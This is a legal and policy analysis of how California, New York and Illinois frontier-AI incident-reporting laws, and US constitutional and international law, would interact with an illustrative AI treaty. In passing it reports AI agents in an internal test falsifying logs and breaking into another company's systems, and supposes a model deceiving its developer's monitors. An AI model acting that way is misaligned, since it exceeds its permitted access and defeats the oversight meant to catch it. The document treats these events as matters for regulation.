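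Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, raised an objection to the proposal about competition. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, that the cost of constant monitoring could form a "moat" around established firms. OpenAI had made a similar argument a year earlier, when it warned Newsom that young companies often could not absorb the compliance costs that large ones could. The objection has some force against monitoring, which takes staff and computing power, but much less against reporting, since a report to the state can be a few sentences long. But reporting is hard to separate from monitoring, because a company cannot report an attack it has not noticed, and Hugging Face noticed this one before OpenAI recognised its own agents.

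OpenAI's wording would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It would probably not have covered a foreign spy's theft of a model's weights, because the model would have done nothing. Arnold and Llerena favour a wider test that would require reports of model theft and loss of control even where nobody is hurt. It would also ask whether an event was unexpected, showed advanced ability in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, or exposed a failure of safety or security. They also want regulators to be able to adjust the list, because an event that is surprising this year may be routine and well understood in three years.

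California's legislature was in the last days of its session when OpenAI made its request, and the definition has not changed. The recommendations Newsom's administration published in November leave the matter to the next governor and legislature. A treaty could adopt its own, wider definition of a serious incident. The United States would then have to report events that no state office had a legal reason to know about, and it could break the treaty even if every company and state official had obeyed state law.

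### What a report has to contain

If OpenAI had decided that the deception test applied, it could have reported the four items that SB 53 requires (the date, the reasons, a short description and any internal use) in one sentence. It might have written that between 9 and 13 July models in an internal test had falsified logs and entered another company's systems, and that it considered this to be deception that showed increased catastrophic risk. That would arguably have been enough, because the law does not expressly require the developer to identify the model or the victim, explain what it has done in response, or state whether the danger is over.

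Illinois requires slightly less. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, enacted as SB 315, requires the developer's report to include the date, the reasons and the short statement. The Act lists the question about internal use only among the items that the state's reporting system must accommodate.

Arnold and Llerena list what an official would need to know to judge how worrying the Hugging Face attack was. The list includes how secure the test environment was, what instructions and incentives the models had, how long OpenAI took to notice, whether there had been earlier warnings, and whether any harm was continuing. A treaty organisation would also need to know whether the same thing could soon happen in another member country, because the agents had exploited a previously unknown flaw in software that companies elsewhere might have been using.

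A short first report is reasonable in itself, because a company in an emergency should focus on fixing the problem. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at first where a longer report would interfere with that work, and a full account once the event is over or when officials ask. The state laws require the notice but not the full account.

New York has the best chance of filling the gap. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows the new office in the Department of Financial Services to consider further reporting requirements, and gives "post-critical safety incident information" as an example. New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to name three contacts, one of whom is responsible for receiving inquiries from the state office "or other governmental entities". A national authority could therefore find out whom to ask,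 but the clause does not clearly oblige anyone to answer.

Even a company that cooperates with outside researchers may limit what they examine. OpenAI restricted METR and Redwood Research to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The researchers also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident. Treaty inspectors would want to examine those subjects first.

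### Who may receive a report

SB 53 lets California's Attorney General or Cal OES send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments or international organisations as recipients. Before sending a report, they must "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security.

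That omission may not matter much, because an AI treaty would presumably work like the chemical weapons system, in which companies report to the federal government and it deals with the organisation in The Hague. SB 53 permits California to send reports to the federal government, as a national authority would need, and has no rule on what federal officials may do with them afterwards. The main weakness is that the law uses the word "may", so Cal OES can lawfully send a report the same day, wait a month or never send it.

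| State | What the office may send | To whom | Weighing of trade secrets and security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | Incident reports and whistleblower reports | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Compulsory |
| New York | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk assessments | "Other governmental entities" | Optional |
| Illinois | Incident reports | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Compulsory |

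The three laws differ most over the summaries of internal-use assessments, in which large developers describe the catastrophic risks of models they use in-house. These summaries may be more valuable to a treaty organisation than the incident reports, because a company's most capable models are often unreleased and a summary could reveal alarming behaviour that never became a reportable incident. But the transmission clauses in California and Illinois, which list what state offices may send to Washington, leave out the summaries. Both laws also require officials to limit access to people with "a specific need to know". A federal official might claim such a need, but that would be hard to argue given the omission from the transmission clauses.

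Arnold and Llerena criticise restrictions of this kind. They argue that assessments of unreleased models are among the most likely sources of information relevant to national security, and that such information is of little use if it is "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". They also think states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to deal with national security. The criticism applies equally to California, but not to New York, whose office may send both the summaries and the incident reports to other governmental entities.

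The New York State Senate's text does not define "governmental entities". The safer reading is public bodies within the United States, though a lawyer could try to stretch the phrase to cover a foreign government or an intergovernmental organisation. The factors the office may weigh are more helpful to a treaty. They include "legal or regulatory obligations" and the need to coordinate with other agencies, so a federal duty to report abroad would give the office a good reason to send a report to the federal government, but would not require it to do so.

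A drafting problem in California and Illinois could delay an incident report in a case like Hugging Face. The need-to-know rule applies to "any reports related to internal use", which on its face includes a report of an incident in an internal test. The rule probably covers only the risk summaries, since it comes straight after the clause on them and the transmission clauses specifically allow incident reports to be sent. But a cautious official who noticed the conflict might ask for legal advice before forwarding anything, and getting that advice could easily take longer than 72 hours.

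Companies will also care whether a report stays confidential after it leaves the state. All three laws exempt incident reports from state public-records requests. A copy held by a federal agency comes under the federal Freedom of Information Act, so a developer would have to rely on that act's exemptions for trade secrets and some national security material instead of the state exemption. Arnold and Llerena, who want much more sharing, accept that it needs clear rules on confidentiality. They note that the European Union's AI Act already allows the European Commission and member countries to exchange confidential information with countries outside the Union under confidentiality agreements.

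### Reporting to a federal body instead

California can accept an equivalent federal reporting standard in place of its own, and New York and Illinois have similar powers. A developer that opted for a federal standard designated in this way would report directly to a federal body, which might be the national authority.

The clauses are not identical:

- New York leaves the choice to its office, as California does to Cal OES, but a developer that follows the federal standard must send the office a copy of each report at the same time as it reports to the federal authorities.
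- Illinois provides that its emergency management agency "shall designate" one or more federal standards that qualify. To qualify, a standard must also require independent audits equivalent to the state's own. In return, meeting it can count as compliance with the whole act, while in California and New York it counts only towards incident reporting.

A federal law that required fast incident reports but no audits could therefore satisfy California and New York and still leave developers filing separately in Illinois. If the federal deadline were ten days, Cal OES might accept it, but New York and Illinois could hardly treat it as equivalent to 72 hours.

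None of the three states appears to have designated a federal standard yet. The reporting page of Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* directs developers to the state's own portal and mentions no federal alternative. The states have little to designate, because no federal law requires frontier developers to report these incidents.

The federal standard can be a guidance document rather than a statute, however, provided that it sets out reporting standards and aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that opts in must then meet the federal standard, so guidance that is only advisory under federal law could become binding on that developer under California law.

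Letting developers opt into federal reporting guidance is a neat possibility but probably a weak foundation for a treaty, because each developer decides whether to opt in and can withdraw by notifying the state. If the federal guidance defined incidents more widely than state law, to cover events like the Hugging Face attack, a company that opted in would be volunteering to report more than state law requires. Some might do so for the convenience of a single federal standard, and others would stay with the state's rules.

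### How late the news could arrive

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, engineers at a large frontier developer find that one of its public models has deceived the company's monitors in a way that plainly increases catastrophic risk. All three states' reporting duties should be in force by then, and the incident clearly meets the definition. The engineers tell the company's lawyers, who agree at once that the law applies.

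If the 72 hours in the illustrative treaty also run from that moment, the United States must report to the treaty organisation by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March. The company has the same deadline for reporting to New York and Illinois, so if it uses its full allowance, the state offices will receive the news when the country's own report is due. California's deadline is 16 March. A national authority that relied on California could hear of the incident 12 days after the treaty deadline, and later still if Cal OES took time to decide whether to forward the report, since none of the three laws sets a deadline for that.

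The example simplifies matters by starting every reporting period at the same time. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the critical safety incident, while Illinois's 72 hours begin when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois period as matching New York's. The lengths do match, but New York's period has two possible starting points, the same reasonable belief and the company's own determination that an incident has occurred. New York's act joins them with "or" and does not specify which prevails.

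Now suppose that the engineers have the facts on 1 March but the lawyers take until 11 March to conclude that the event qualifies.

| Duty | If the lawyers agree on 1 March | If they agree on 11 March |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illustrative treaty | 4 March | 4 March |
| Illinois | 4 March | 4 March |
| New York | 4 March | 4 March, or 14 March if the company may count from its determination |
| California | 16 March | 16 March, or 26 March if "discovering" means reaching a legal conclusion |

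If California's law is read in the way most favourable to the company, the national authority would learn of the incident 22 days late. Negotiators could avoid this breach by starting the treaty's reporting period only when the national authority learns of an incident. The United States would then have until 29 March to report and would comply, but the information would be four weeks old. It would also have a reason not to question its companies closely.

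The 24-hour rule for emergencies in California, New York and Illinois would not reliably get reports to a treaty body. A company may be able to satisfy the rule by telling a local police force, which has no duty under these laws to inform the federal government.

New York's shorter deadline may also not apply to some unreleased models, the ones for which a treaty would need it most. The RAISE Act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A released model will nearly always meet that test, but an unreleased model that a company builds and tests entirely in California may not, unless its agents escape and act in New York.

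In the Hugging Face case, the public learned the main facts sooner than California's law would have required. A 15-day limit would have expired on 24 July, three days after OpenAI's announcement, even if counted from the first day of the attack, 9 July. When a company does not come forward, the public can take months to find out. OpenAI's agents reportedly hijacked the German website in May, and the public learned of it from Reuters in September.

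## A country's responsibility for what its states do

If California's emergency office held an incident report past the illustrative treaty's 72-hour deadline, the other member countries would complain to the federal government, because California is not a party to the treaty. Under international law, the federal government could not defend itself by saying that a state official had made the decision or that the President had no power to overrule it, even though both statements would be true.

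### Why a constitution is no defence

The main rule comes from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement about how treaties work. Under Article 27, reproduced in Trans-Lex's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a country "may not invoke the provisions of its internal law as justification" for failing to perform a treaty. Internal law includes the constitution. The one exception is Article 46, under which a country can sometimes argue that its consent to a treaty was invalid because it plainly violated a fundamental domestic rule about who may make treaties. That might help a country whose president had joined without authority, but it would not help one whose state officials ignored a treaty that the country had properly joined.

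The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 but never ratified it. This makes little difference, because courts applied the rule long before the Convention was adopted in 1969. The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that reports to the UN General Assembly, traces the rule to the *Wimbledon* case of 1923. Germany had refused to let a ship through the Kiel Canal because its own neutrality orders forbade the passage. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), held that those orders could not prevail over the Treaty of Versailles.

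A country is also responsible for what its state officials do. Article 4 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility (where "State" means a sovereign country) treats the conduct of any government organ as the country's own act, whether the organ belongs to the central government or to a "territorial unit". The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice has called the rule behind Article 4 well established and customary, so it binds countries even without a treaty.

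Under the Commission's commentary, a federal country is responsible for what its states do whether or not the federal parliament has the power to make them comply. A French-Mexican claims commission had reached the same view by 1929, holding that a federal country is responsible for its states even where its constitution denies the central government any control over them. The United States won compensation from Colombia under this rule in the *Montijo* arbitration of the 1870s, over an American-owned steamer seized in Panama, then a Colombian state. The Commission treats that case as the start of this line of decisions.

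### Attribution, breach and the power to repair

Under Article 2 of the International Law Commission's articles, a country is responsible only for conduct that counts as its own (attribution) and falls short of what it promised (breach). A poor decision by a state official is therefore not enough if no treaty forbids it.

A company's conduct, unlike an official's, does not normally count as the country's own. The Commission gives the example of a crowd that seizes an embassy. The host country is not responsible for the crowd's actions, but it is responsible if it fails to take the necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it. Similarly, an AI company's secret training run would not be an act of the United States, but the country's failure to declare the run could break the illustrative treaty.

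A country's own law determines whether its central government has the power to stop or repair a breach, and Article 2 does not mention that power. It often determines whether anyone gets a remedy, as the United States found in two cases about foreigners on death row.

### LaGrand and Avena

Article 36 of the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations (1963) requires officials who arrest a foreigner to tell that person without delay of the right to have their consulate informed. State and local police make most arrests in the United States, so keeping the federal government's promise depends on thousands of officers who don't work for it.

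Arizona police arrested Karl and Walter LaGrand, two German brothers, after a killing during an attempted bank robbery in 1982. A state court sentenced them to death in 1984. Authorities did not formally notify the brothers of their consular rights until December 1998. By then, American courts would not consider the failure to notify them earlier, because the brothers' lawyers had not raised it in the state proceedings.

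Arizona executed Karl on 24 February 1999. Germany went to the ICJ on 2 March, the evening before Walter was due to be executed, and the court issued an emergency order the next day. In the order, which the International Law Commission quotes, the court told the United States to "take all measures at its disposal" to prevent the execution while the case continued. The court also stated that the Governor of Arizona was obliged to act in line with the country's international undertakings. The State Department passed the order to the governor without comment. Arizona's clemency board had recommended a delay, but the governor let the execution go ahead that day.

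In June 2001, the ICJ held that the emergency order was legally binding and that the United States had breached both the order and the consular convention. If German nationals again received severe sentences without being told of their rights, the United States would have to allow "review and reconsideration" of the conviction and sentence, by means of its own choosing.

The court's treatment of the emergency order is the most useful part of the case for anyone drafting an AI treaty. The judges accepted that the order did not require the United States to use powers it did not have. But the federal government could at least have asked the governor for a stay, and it only forwarded a document. A country's domestic powers can therefore affect whether it is in breach, if its obligation is only to do what it can. A duty to report within 72 hours has no such limit, so a country that misses the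 deadline is in breach whatever its domestic powers.

In *Avena*, Mexico raised the same problem on behalf of 52 of its nationals on death row, most of them in California and Texas. In March 2004, the ICJ found that American officials had failed to inform 51 of them of their rights in time. It again ordered review and reconsideration, and added that courts should carry it out, not clemency boards alone.

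The states responded differently. In Oklahoma, Governor Brad Henry commuted the death sentence of Osbaldo Torres, one of the 51, within two months of the judgment. Texas resisted. President George W. Bush told state courts in 2005 to give effect to the ruling, but in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the US Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor Bush's instruction bound those courts. Mexico returned to the ICJ, which ordered the United States in July 2008 to prevent five executions while it considered the new request. Texas executed José Medellín on 5 August. The ICJ held the following January that the United States had breached that order too. Texas later executed others covered by the *Avena* judgment, including Humberto Leal García in 2011.

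In both cases, there was little doubt that the conduct was attributable to the United States, and the breach of the consular convention was clear. But the United States lacked a reliable domestic way to repair the breach. About a week after Bush's instruction, it also reduced its exposure to such disputes by withdrawing from the protocol that allowed other countries to bring them to the ICJ. Members of an AI treaty might worry about the withdrawal as a precedent as much as about the executions.

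Murder sentences are an extreme test because they are so politically charged, and a governor has little to gain from pleasing a foreign court. A state AI office would probably be willing to help a treaty organisation, and a slow legal review is a likelier problem than a refusal. But a governor fighting the White House over preemption might be less cooperative, and *LaGrand* shows how little forwarding a letter can achieve.

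### Federal clauses

Some treaties modify the general rule with a federal clause, which limits a federal country's obligations where its states hold the power to act. The International Law Commission accepts such clauses as exceptions, but only between the parties to the treaty and only for the matters it covers. Its example is Article 34 of the World Heritage Convention (1972). Under that article, a federal country has the same obligations as a non-federal one where its central legislature has jurisdiction. Where the states have jurisdiction and the constitution does not oblige them to legislate, the federal government need only inform the states of the provisions and recommend that they adopt them.

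The clause appeals to federal governments because they dislike answering for officials they don't control. *Treaty Based Claims* (2017) records central governments' discomfort with this. The clause can therefore bring in federations that might otherwise stay out of a treaty altogether.

A federal clause gives the parties unequal duties. If France and a federation covered by such a clause both join, France must secure a result across its whole territory, while the federation may only have to recommend action to its states. The French government would also need to understand the other country's constitution to know what that country had promised. The 1951 Refugee Convention eases that difficulty a little by requiring a federal party to supply, on request, a statement of federal and state law and practice on any provision.

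Federal clauses overlap with reservations and can be hard to tell apart from them. A reservation is a statement a country makes when it signs or joins a treaty, excluding or changing the effect of a provision for itself. Other countries can object to it, and it must not defeat the treaty's purpose. The World Heritage clause is part of the treaty that all parties accepted, and it applies to every federal party without any statement. Some newer treaties combine the two by including a federal clause that benefits a country only if it makes a reservation the clause allows.

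Article 50 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) extends the covenant to all parts of federal countries "without any limitations or exceptions". This mostly confirms the rule that a treaty normally binds a country throughout its territory, but it also prevents a federation from arguing that the negotiators meant to leave its states out. The article does not give the central government any new power over the states. When the United States joined the covenant in 1992, it added an understanding that state and local governments would carry out the parts within their jurisdiction.

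The Chemical Weapons Convention has no federal clause and allows no reservations to its articles. This suits an inspection treaty, because its members need to know that chemical plants are open to inspectors in every state of a federal country.

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001) gives federal countries more leeway. Article 41 lets a federal country reserve the right to carry out the chapter on domestic criminal law and investigations in line with its own division of power between the central government and the states. The country must still be able to co-operate with other countries and must have a broad and effective capacity to enforce the law. It may not use the reservation to exclude or substantially diminish its duties under that chapter. The United States made this reservation when it ratified in 2006. The concession is fairly small in practice, since federal law already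 covers most serious computer crime, leaving the states mainly minor or purely local conduct.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The closest existing model for an AI treaty's federal clause, Article 33 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, is weaker. The Council, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. Article 33 lets a federal country "reserve the right to assume obligations" consistent with the fundamental principles that govern relations between its central government and its states (Council of Europe, 2024). The only condition is that the convention "shall apply to the central government".

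Article 33 lacks the Budapest safeguards. It does not forbid a federal country from substantially reducing its duties or require it to maintain any overall level of enforcement. Where a matter falls within the states' jurisdiction and the constitution does not oblige them to legislate, the federal government must inform them of the provisions "with its favourable opinion" and encourage them to act, but a state could still decline.

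How far the clause reduces a federal country's obligations depends on what it means to apply the convention to the central government. It could mean only that federal agencies must follow the rules when they use AI themselves. It could also mean that the central government must do everything within its constitutional powers, including passing laws that bind companies. The second reading seems better, because the Council of Europe's explanatory report justifies the clause by saying that some federal governments "may not be constitutionally competent to fulfil the treaty obligations", and that reason doesn't apply to a government that has the power but chooses not to use it.

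Some of the report's wording could support the opposing side, however. It accepts variations based on a country's "fundamental principles and practices" as well as its constitution, and it mentions measures that a federal country may be unable to require its states "to adopt or maintain". An American lawyer could argue that leaving the regulation of AI companies to the states has become a practice of this kind. The argument looks weak, because the oldest of the state frontier laws is barely a year old and the federal government openly disputes these laws.

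The federal clause has had no practical effect so far. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, Canada and Switzerland. None of the declarations it recorded invoked the clause, though a country that has only signed can still do so when it ratifies. Only the European Union had ratified, on 15 May.

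The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts toward the five but not toward the three. Four more are needed, including three from member countries. If all four arrived in December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027, because its text sets a three-month wait and then a start on the first day of the following month.

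Article 26 requires each party to "establish or designate one or more effective mechanisms" for oversight. The oversight bodies must act independently and impartially and have the powers, expertise and resources they need. If a country has several, it must help them to co-operate where practicable. The explanatory report adds that a country can give the work to existing bodies. An oversight body may also sit inside a government department if it is sufficiently separate from the people it oversees. Three state regulators and a federal agency could perhaps meet these requirements together.

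But the convention does not require such a body to do the work of a national authority, such as collecting declarations of training runs, passing on incident reports or receiving inspectors. Each country reports on its own measures to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The convention also excludes national defence, activities that protect national security, and research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Much of what an inspection treaty would cover therefore falls outside it, and a loose federal clause does less harm in a treaty of broad principles than it would in one with deadlines.

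### A state office that keeps the report

Suppose a developer reports a critical safety incident to Cal OES a few hours after discovering it. The office takes legal advice before forwarding the report, as SB 53 allows, and the national authority receives it ten days later.

If the 72 hours run from the discovery, the United States is in breach by Thursday. Cal OES is an organ of a territorial unit, so its delay counts as the country's. It does not matter that Cal OES obeyed California law, because under Article 3 of the International Law Commission's articles, whether an act is wrongful depends only on international law. No official would need to be at fault, because the country's failure to deliver the report it promised would itself be the breach.

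The result is less certain if the period starts when "the country" learns of the incident. The Commission's rules attribute conduct to a country, and whether they also attribute knowledge depends partly on the treaty's wording. The other members would argue that a country cannot escape responsibility by dividing itself into separate offices. They would probably have the better case, since the Commission says something close to this about internal subdivision.

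Private verifiers could raise a similar problem. Article 5 attributes to a country the conduct of bodies that its law empowers "to exercise elements of the governmental authority". An auditor that a company hires to check its paperwork probably does not qualify. But the article might cover a verification organisation that California licensed and placed in a lab to decide whether the company met the state's standards. If that organisation concealed an incident, the United States could be responsible, even if no federal official had ever dealt with it.

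### A state law that keeps inspectors out

Suppose that the treaty gives inspectors a right to see records at declared data centres, and that a state passes a law forbidding AI companies to show safety records to foreign officials. Inspectors reach a declared data centre after the required 120 hours' notice, and the company refuses to open its files. The company is following state law, but the United States is in breach of the treaty because it promised access.

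When a breach begins depends on what the treaty requires. If it requires only that inspectors receive access, the breach probably begins when they are refused, and a conflicting law could go unused for years without causing a breach. If the treaty also requires members to adopt whatever laws are necessary to carry it out, as the chemical convention does, other countries could complain much sooner, without having to show that the missing or conflicting law had harmed them. The International Law Commission makes this point about treaties that require a uniform law, where failing to enact the law is itself the breach.

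The United States would then have to stop the breach if it was continuing and, if circumstances required it, give assurances that it would not happen again. It would also owe reparation for any injury. For a late incident report, it might have to hand over the full file and compensate any country that could prove the delay had caused it loss, or it might have to make a formal acknowledgement or apology. Where the treaty protects an interest that all its members share, any member can demand compliance, even if the breach did not harm it.

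An injured member could also take countermeasures by temporarily suspending some of its own obligations towards the United States. It would normally have to ask the United States to comply first and offer to negotiate, and its response would have to be proportionate. This remedy suits an information-sharing treaty poorly, because if a rival responded to a withheld report by withholding its own, every member would have less information. Negotiators can replace these general rules with special ones, and they probably should do so for an AI treaty.

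### What a federal clause would change

A federal clause could change whether Cal OES's delay broke the treaty, though it would not change the delay's length. Whether it does depends largely on which model clause the negotiators copy.

| Model for the clause | What the United States would owe if a state office kept a report |
| --- | --- |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (no clause) | The report, within 72 hours |
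| Budapest Convention | Probably the report, since a federal country must still co-operate with the others |
| World Heritage Convention | The report, if Congress has the power to require it from the company; otherwise a recommendation to the state |
| AI convention, if the country makes the reservation | On the stricter reading, whatever the federal government has the power to do; on the looser one, little more than encouragement to the state |

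The same differences apply to the state law that keeps inspectors out. Under the looser reading of the AI convention's clause, the federal government could write to the state recommending repeal and claim to have complied, even though inspectors still could not enter the data centre. Under the World Heritage wording, the United States would remain in breach if Congress could have overridden the state law but had not.

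The American case for a broad clause is weaker than it looks, because it rests on the rule that Washington cannot order state offices to run a federal programme, and the illustrative treaty does not require the reports to come from state offices. Congress could require companies to report directly to a federal agency, so delays in a state office would not matter. If the United States refused to join without a clause, the other members might still accept one, since a frontier AI treaty without the United States would miss many of the most capable models. They would have good reason to insist on the World Heritage wording, which excuses a federal government only where it lacks the power to act, not where it has left that power unused.

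## Federal power to carry out an AI treaty in the United States

Congress almost certainly has the power to require frontier developers to declare training runs, report incidents and admit inspectors, with or without a treaty. A President acting alone has very little of that power. The legal form of an AI agreement therefore matters mainly because it determines which chambers of Congress must vote.

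The Constitution sets out one procedure for making an international agreement, a treaty that the President makes with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Presidents also use two others. In a congressional-executive agreement, both houses approve the deal by passing an ordinary statute, as they did for the North American Free Trade Agreement and the 1972 interim agreement limiting American and Soviet missile launchers. In a sole executive agreement, the President relies on the powers of the office, without a vote in Congress. All three bind the United States under international law, but American courts treat them very differently.

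| Form | Who approves it in Washington | Can it bind companies? | Does it override state law? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-executing treaty | President and two-thirds of senators present | Yes, though it probably cannot create crimes or spend money | Yes |
| Non-self-executing treaty | President and two-thirds of senators present | Only through a statute | Only through a statute |
| Congressional-executive agreement | President and majorities in both houses | Yes, if the statute imposes the duty | Yes, where state law conflicts with the statute |
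| Sole executive agreement | President | Only where an existing statute gives the President the power | Rarely |

Approving an AI agreement as a treaty looks harder than approving it by statute, because 34 senators can block a treaty. Most arms-control treaties also need a statute, so the House of Representatives votes under either route. A single statute could both approve an AI agreement and impose the duties on companies.

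Some constitutional lawyers think the most serious international commitments require a two-thirds vote of the Senate, and the Supreme Court has never settled the question. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act lets the United States limit its armaments in a militarily significant way through either a treaty or further legislation by Congress. The Act would probably not cover an agreement on commercial training runs, but it might cover one that capped the models the Pentagon trains.

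### Treaties that need a statute

A self-executing treaty becomes federal law as soon as the United States ratifies it, so judges must apply it, even where state law conflicts with it. A non-self-executing treaty binds the United States under international law, but American judges cannot apply it until Congress passes a statute to implement it.

The leading case on the difference is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). José Medellín, one of the Mexican prisoners covered by the *Avena* judgment, asked the Texas courts to reconsider his case as the ICJ had required. Texas limits repeat petitions from prisoners, and he had raised the consular point too late. He argued that federal law overrode those limits, citing the ICJ's judgment and a memorandum in which President George W. Bush had declared that state courts would give effect to it.

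The argument from the judgment failed because of the wording of the UN Charter. Under Article 94, each member "undertakes to comply" with the ICJ's decisions. Chief Justice John Roberts read this as a promise of future action by the political branches, not an instruction to judges. The charter's only remedy for noncompliance is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Roberts thought the senators who approved the charter could hardly have intended state judges to enforce rulings that the President could block.

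The court's reason for rejecting the memorandum matters more to AI. It called Bush's aims "plainly compelling" but held that a President's authority must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. It applied Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 scheme, in which a President's authority is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, less certain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the President acts against Congress's will. Roberts put Bush in the weakest position because the Senate had approved these treaties on the understanding that they would have no domestic force of their own, so a President who gave them that force was contradicting the Senate.

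The ruling left Presidents free to seek compliance by other lawful means, such as persuasion. The majority also left open whether a President carrying out a treaty can ever set aside state law. Justice John Paul Stevens, who agreed with the result, thought the case was closer than the majority suggested. He wrote that Texas itself had a duty to protect the country's honour and could do so with little burden. Justice Stephen Breyer and two colleagues dissented. They thought the treaties already bound the courts, and they feared the ruling would weaken about 70 other treaties with similar provisions on the ICJ.

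Lawyers still disagree about how broadly to read the case. Geslison (2009) read it as creating a presumption that treaties are not self-executing, and described critics who found this a strange position for justices committed to the Constitution's original meaning. Stevens saw no basis for such a presumption, and Roberts denied that a treaty needs any "talismanic words". Negotiators who want a treaty to have direct effect should still say so in its text, since nobody can be sure which reading a later court will adopt.

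The illustrative treaty would not have direct effect as written. It places its duties on "the country", and a court would probably read them as Roberts read Article 94. Copying the chemical convention would make this even clearer, because its members promise to adopt the necessary measures at home. Stevens used a similar promise in a treaty on plant diseases as his example of language that plainly rules out self-execution.

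Negotiators could instead write that any company starting a training run above 10^26 operations must declare it to the national authority, and add that the clause has the force of domestic law. The Senate might not accept that, since it has attached declarations to some treaties stating that they are not self-executing, including the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992. Lawyers also generally accept that a treaty cannot create a crime or appropriate money by itself, so Congress would still have to enact any criminal penalties and fund the national authority.

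The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing act until October 1998, and the Commerce Department did not issue its rules for industry until December 1999. For those 32 months, the treaty required declarations from the country's chemical industry, but the government had no working system for collecting them. A delay that long under an AI treaty could span several generations of models, so it would be safer to pass the statute before ratifying.

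A self-executing treaty would also be less permanent than it seems. American courts apply a later federal statute over an earlier treaty when the two conflict, even though the United States remains in breach of the treaty under international law.

### Missouri v. Holland

Congress can pass a statute only under a power that the Constitution gives it. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), a case about migratory birds, the Supreme Court considered whether a treaty can supply that power.

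In 1913 Congress passed a law restricting the hunting of migratory birds, but two federal trial courts struck it down because they thought the subject belonged to the states. The federal government then made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, to protect birds that crossed the border, and Congress passed a new hunting law in 1918 to carry it out. Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden, Ray Holland, from enforcing the new law, arguing that a treaty could not give Congress a power it had lacked before.

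Missouri lost by seven votes to two. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that the Constitution gives the federal government the power to make treaties and lets Congress pass laws that are "necessary and proper" to carry out the government's powers. If a treaty is valid, he wrote, "there can be no dispute about the validity of the statute" that carries it out. He added that the birds were a national interest that only joint action with another country could protect. The New York Times quoted his line about the statute's validity when the issue returned to the court in 2014.

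The ruling is uncomfortable because it apparently lets the President and two-thirds of the Senate, with the agreement of one foreign government, expand the powers of Congress at the states' expense. The argument for accepting it is that the United States otherwise could not keep promises on some subjects, and other countries would have less reason to make agreements with it.

Holmes left room for limits on the treaty power, noting that the bird treaty broke no express prohibition in the Constitution. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), most of the justices who ruled against the government agreed that an international agreement cannot override the Bill of Rights. Congress can therefore rely on *Holland* against an objection based on the states' powers, but not against a company's objection to an unreasonable search.

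It is also unclear whether Holmes's rule extends to an agreement that both houses approve by statute, since he was interpreting the power to make treaties. If it does not, using this easier process would mean giving up the extra power Congress has under *Holland*. That would be a serious drawback for a treaty on family law or local policing, but probably not for one on AI companies.

### Bond v. United States

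The most serious recent challenge to *Holland* came in a case under the act that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her close friend Myrlinda Haynes was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond took an arsenic compound from her employer, bought a second toxic chemical online, and over several months spread them on Haynes's mailbox, front doorknob and car door handles. Haynes usually noticed the powder and suffered one minor burn on her thumb. Postal inspectors caught Bond on camera.

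Federal prosecutors charged Bond with stealing mail and with possessing and using a chemical weapon. Arms Control Law's *Chemical Weapons before the US Supreme Court* (2014) describes how the case proceeded. Bond argued that the 1998 act violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. The trial court rejected this argument, and she pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal. An appeals court held that she had no standing to make the argument, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2011. The appeals court then rejected her argument on its merits, and she returned to the Supreme Court. By then, according to Marquette University Law School, she was asking the justices to overrule *Holland*.

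Read literally, the act covered Bond's conduct, because her chemicals could kill and she had no peaceful purpose. Section 229 forbids anyone to knowingly possess or use a chemical weapon, and the definition covers any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals, unless the person has a peaceful purpose.

In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless voted to overturn her conviction. Roberts, writing for six of them, avoided the constitutional question by reading the statute narrowly. He assumed that Congress leaves ordinary local crime to the states unless it clearly indicates otherwise. Read literally, section 229 would make a federal criminal of a parent who thought of killing the family goldfish with vinegar. Nobody would call vinegar a chemical weapon, and the convention behind the act was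 about war and terrorism. Preventing chemical warfare, Roberts wrote, did not require the federal government to "reach into the kitchen cupboard". He therefore found the definition ambiguous in this setting and held that it did not cover Bond's conduct.

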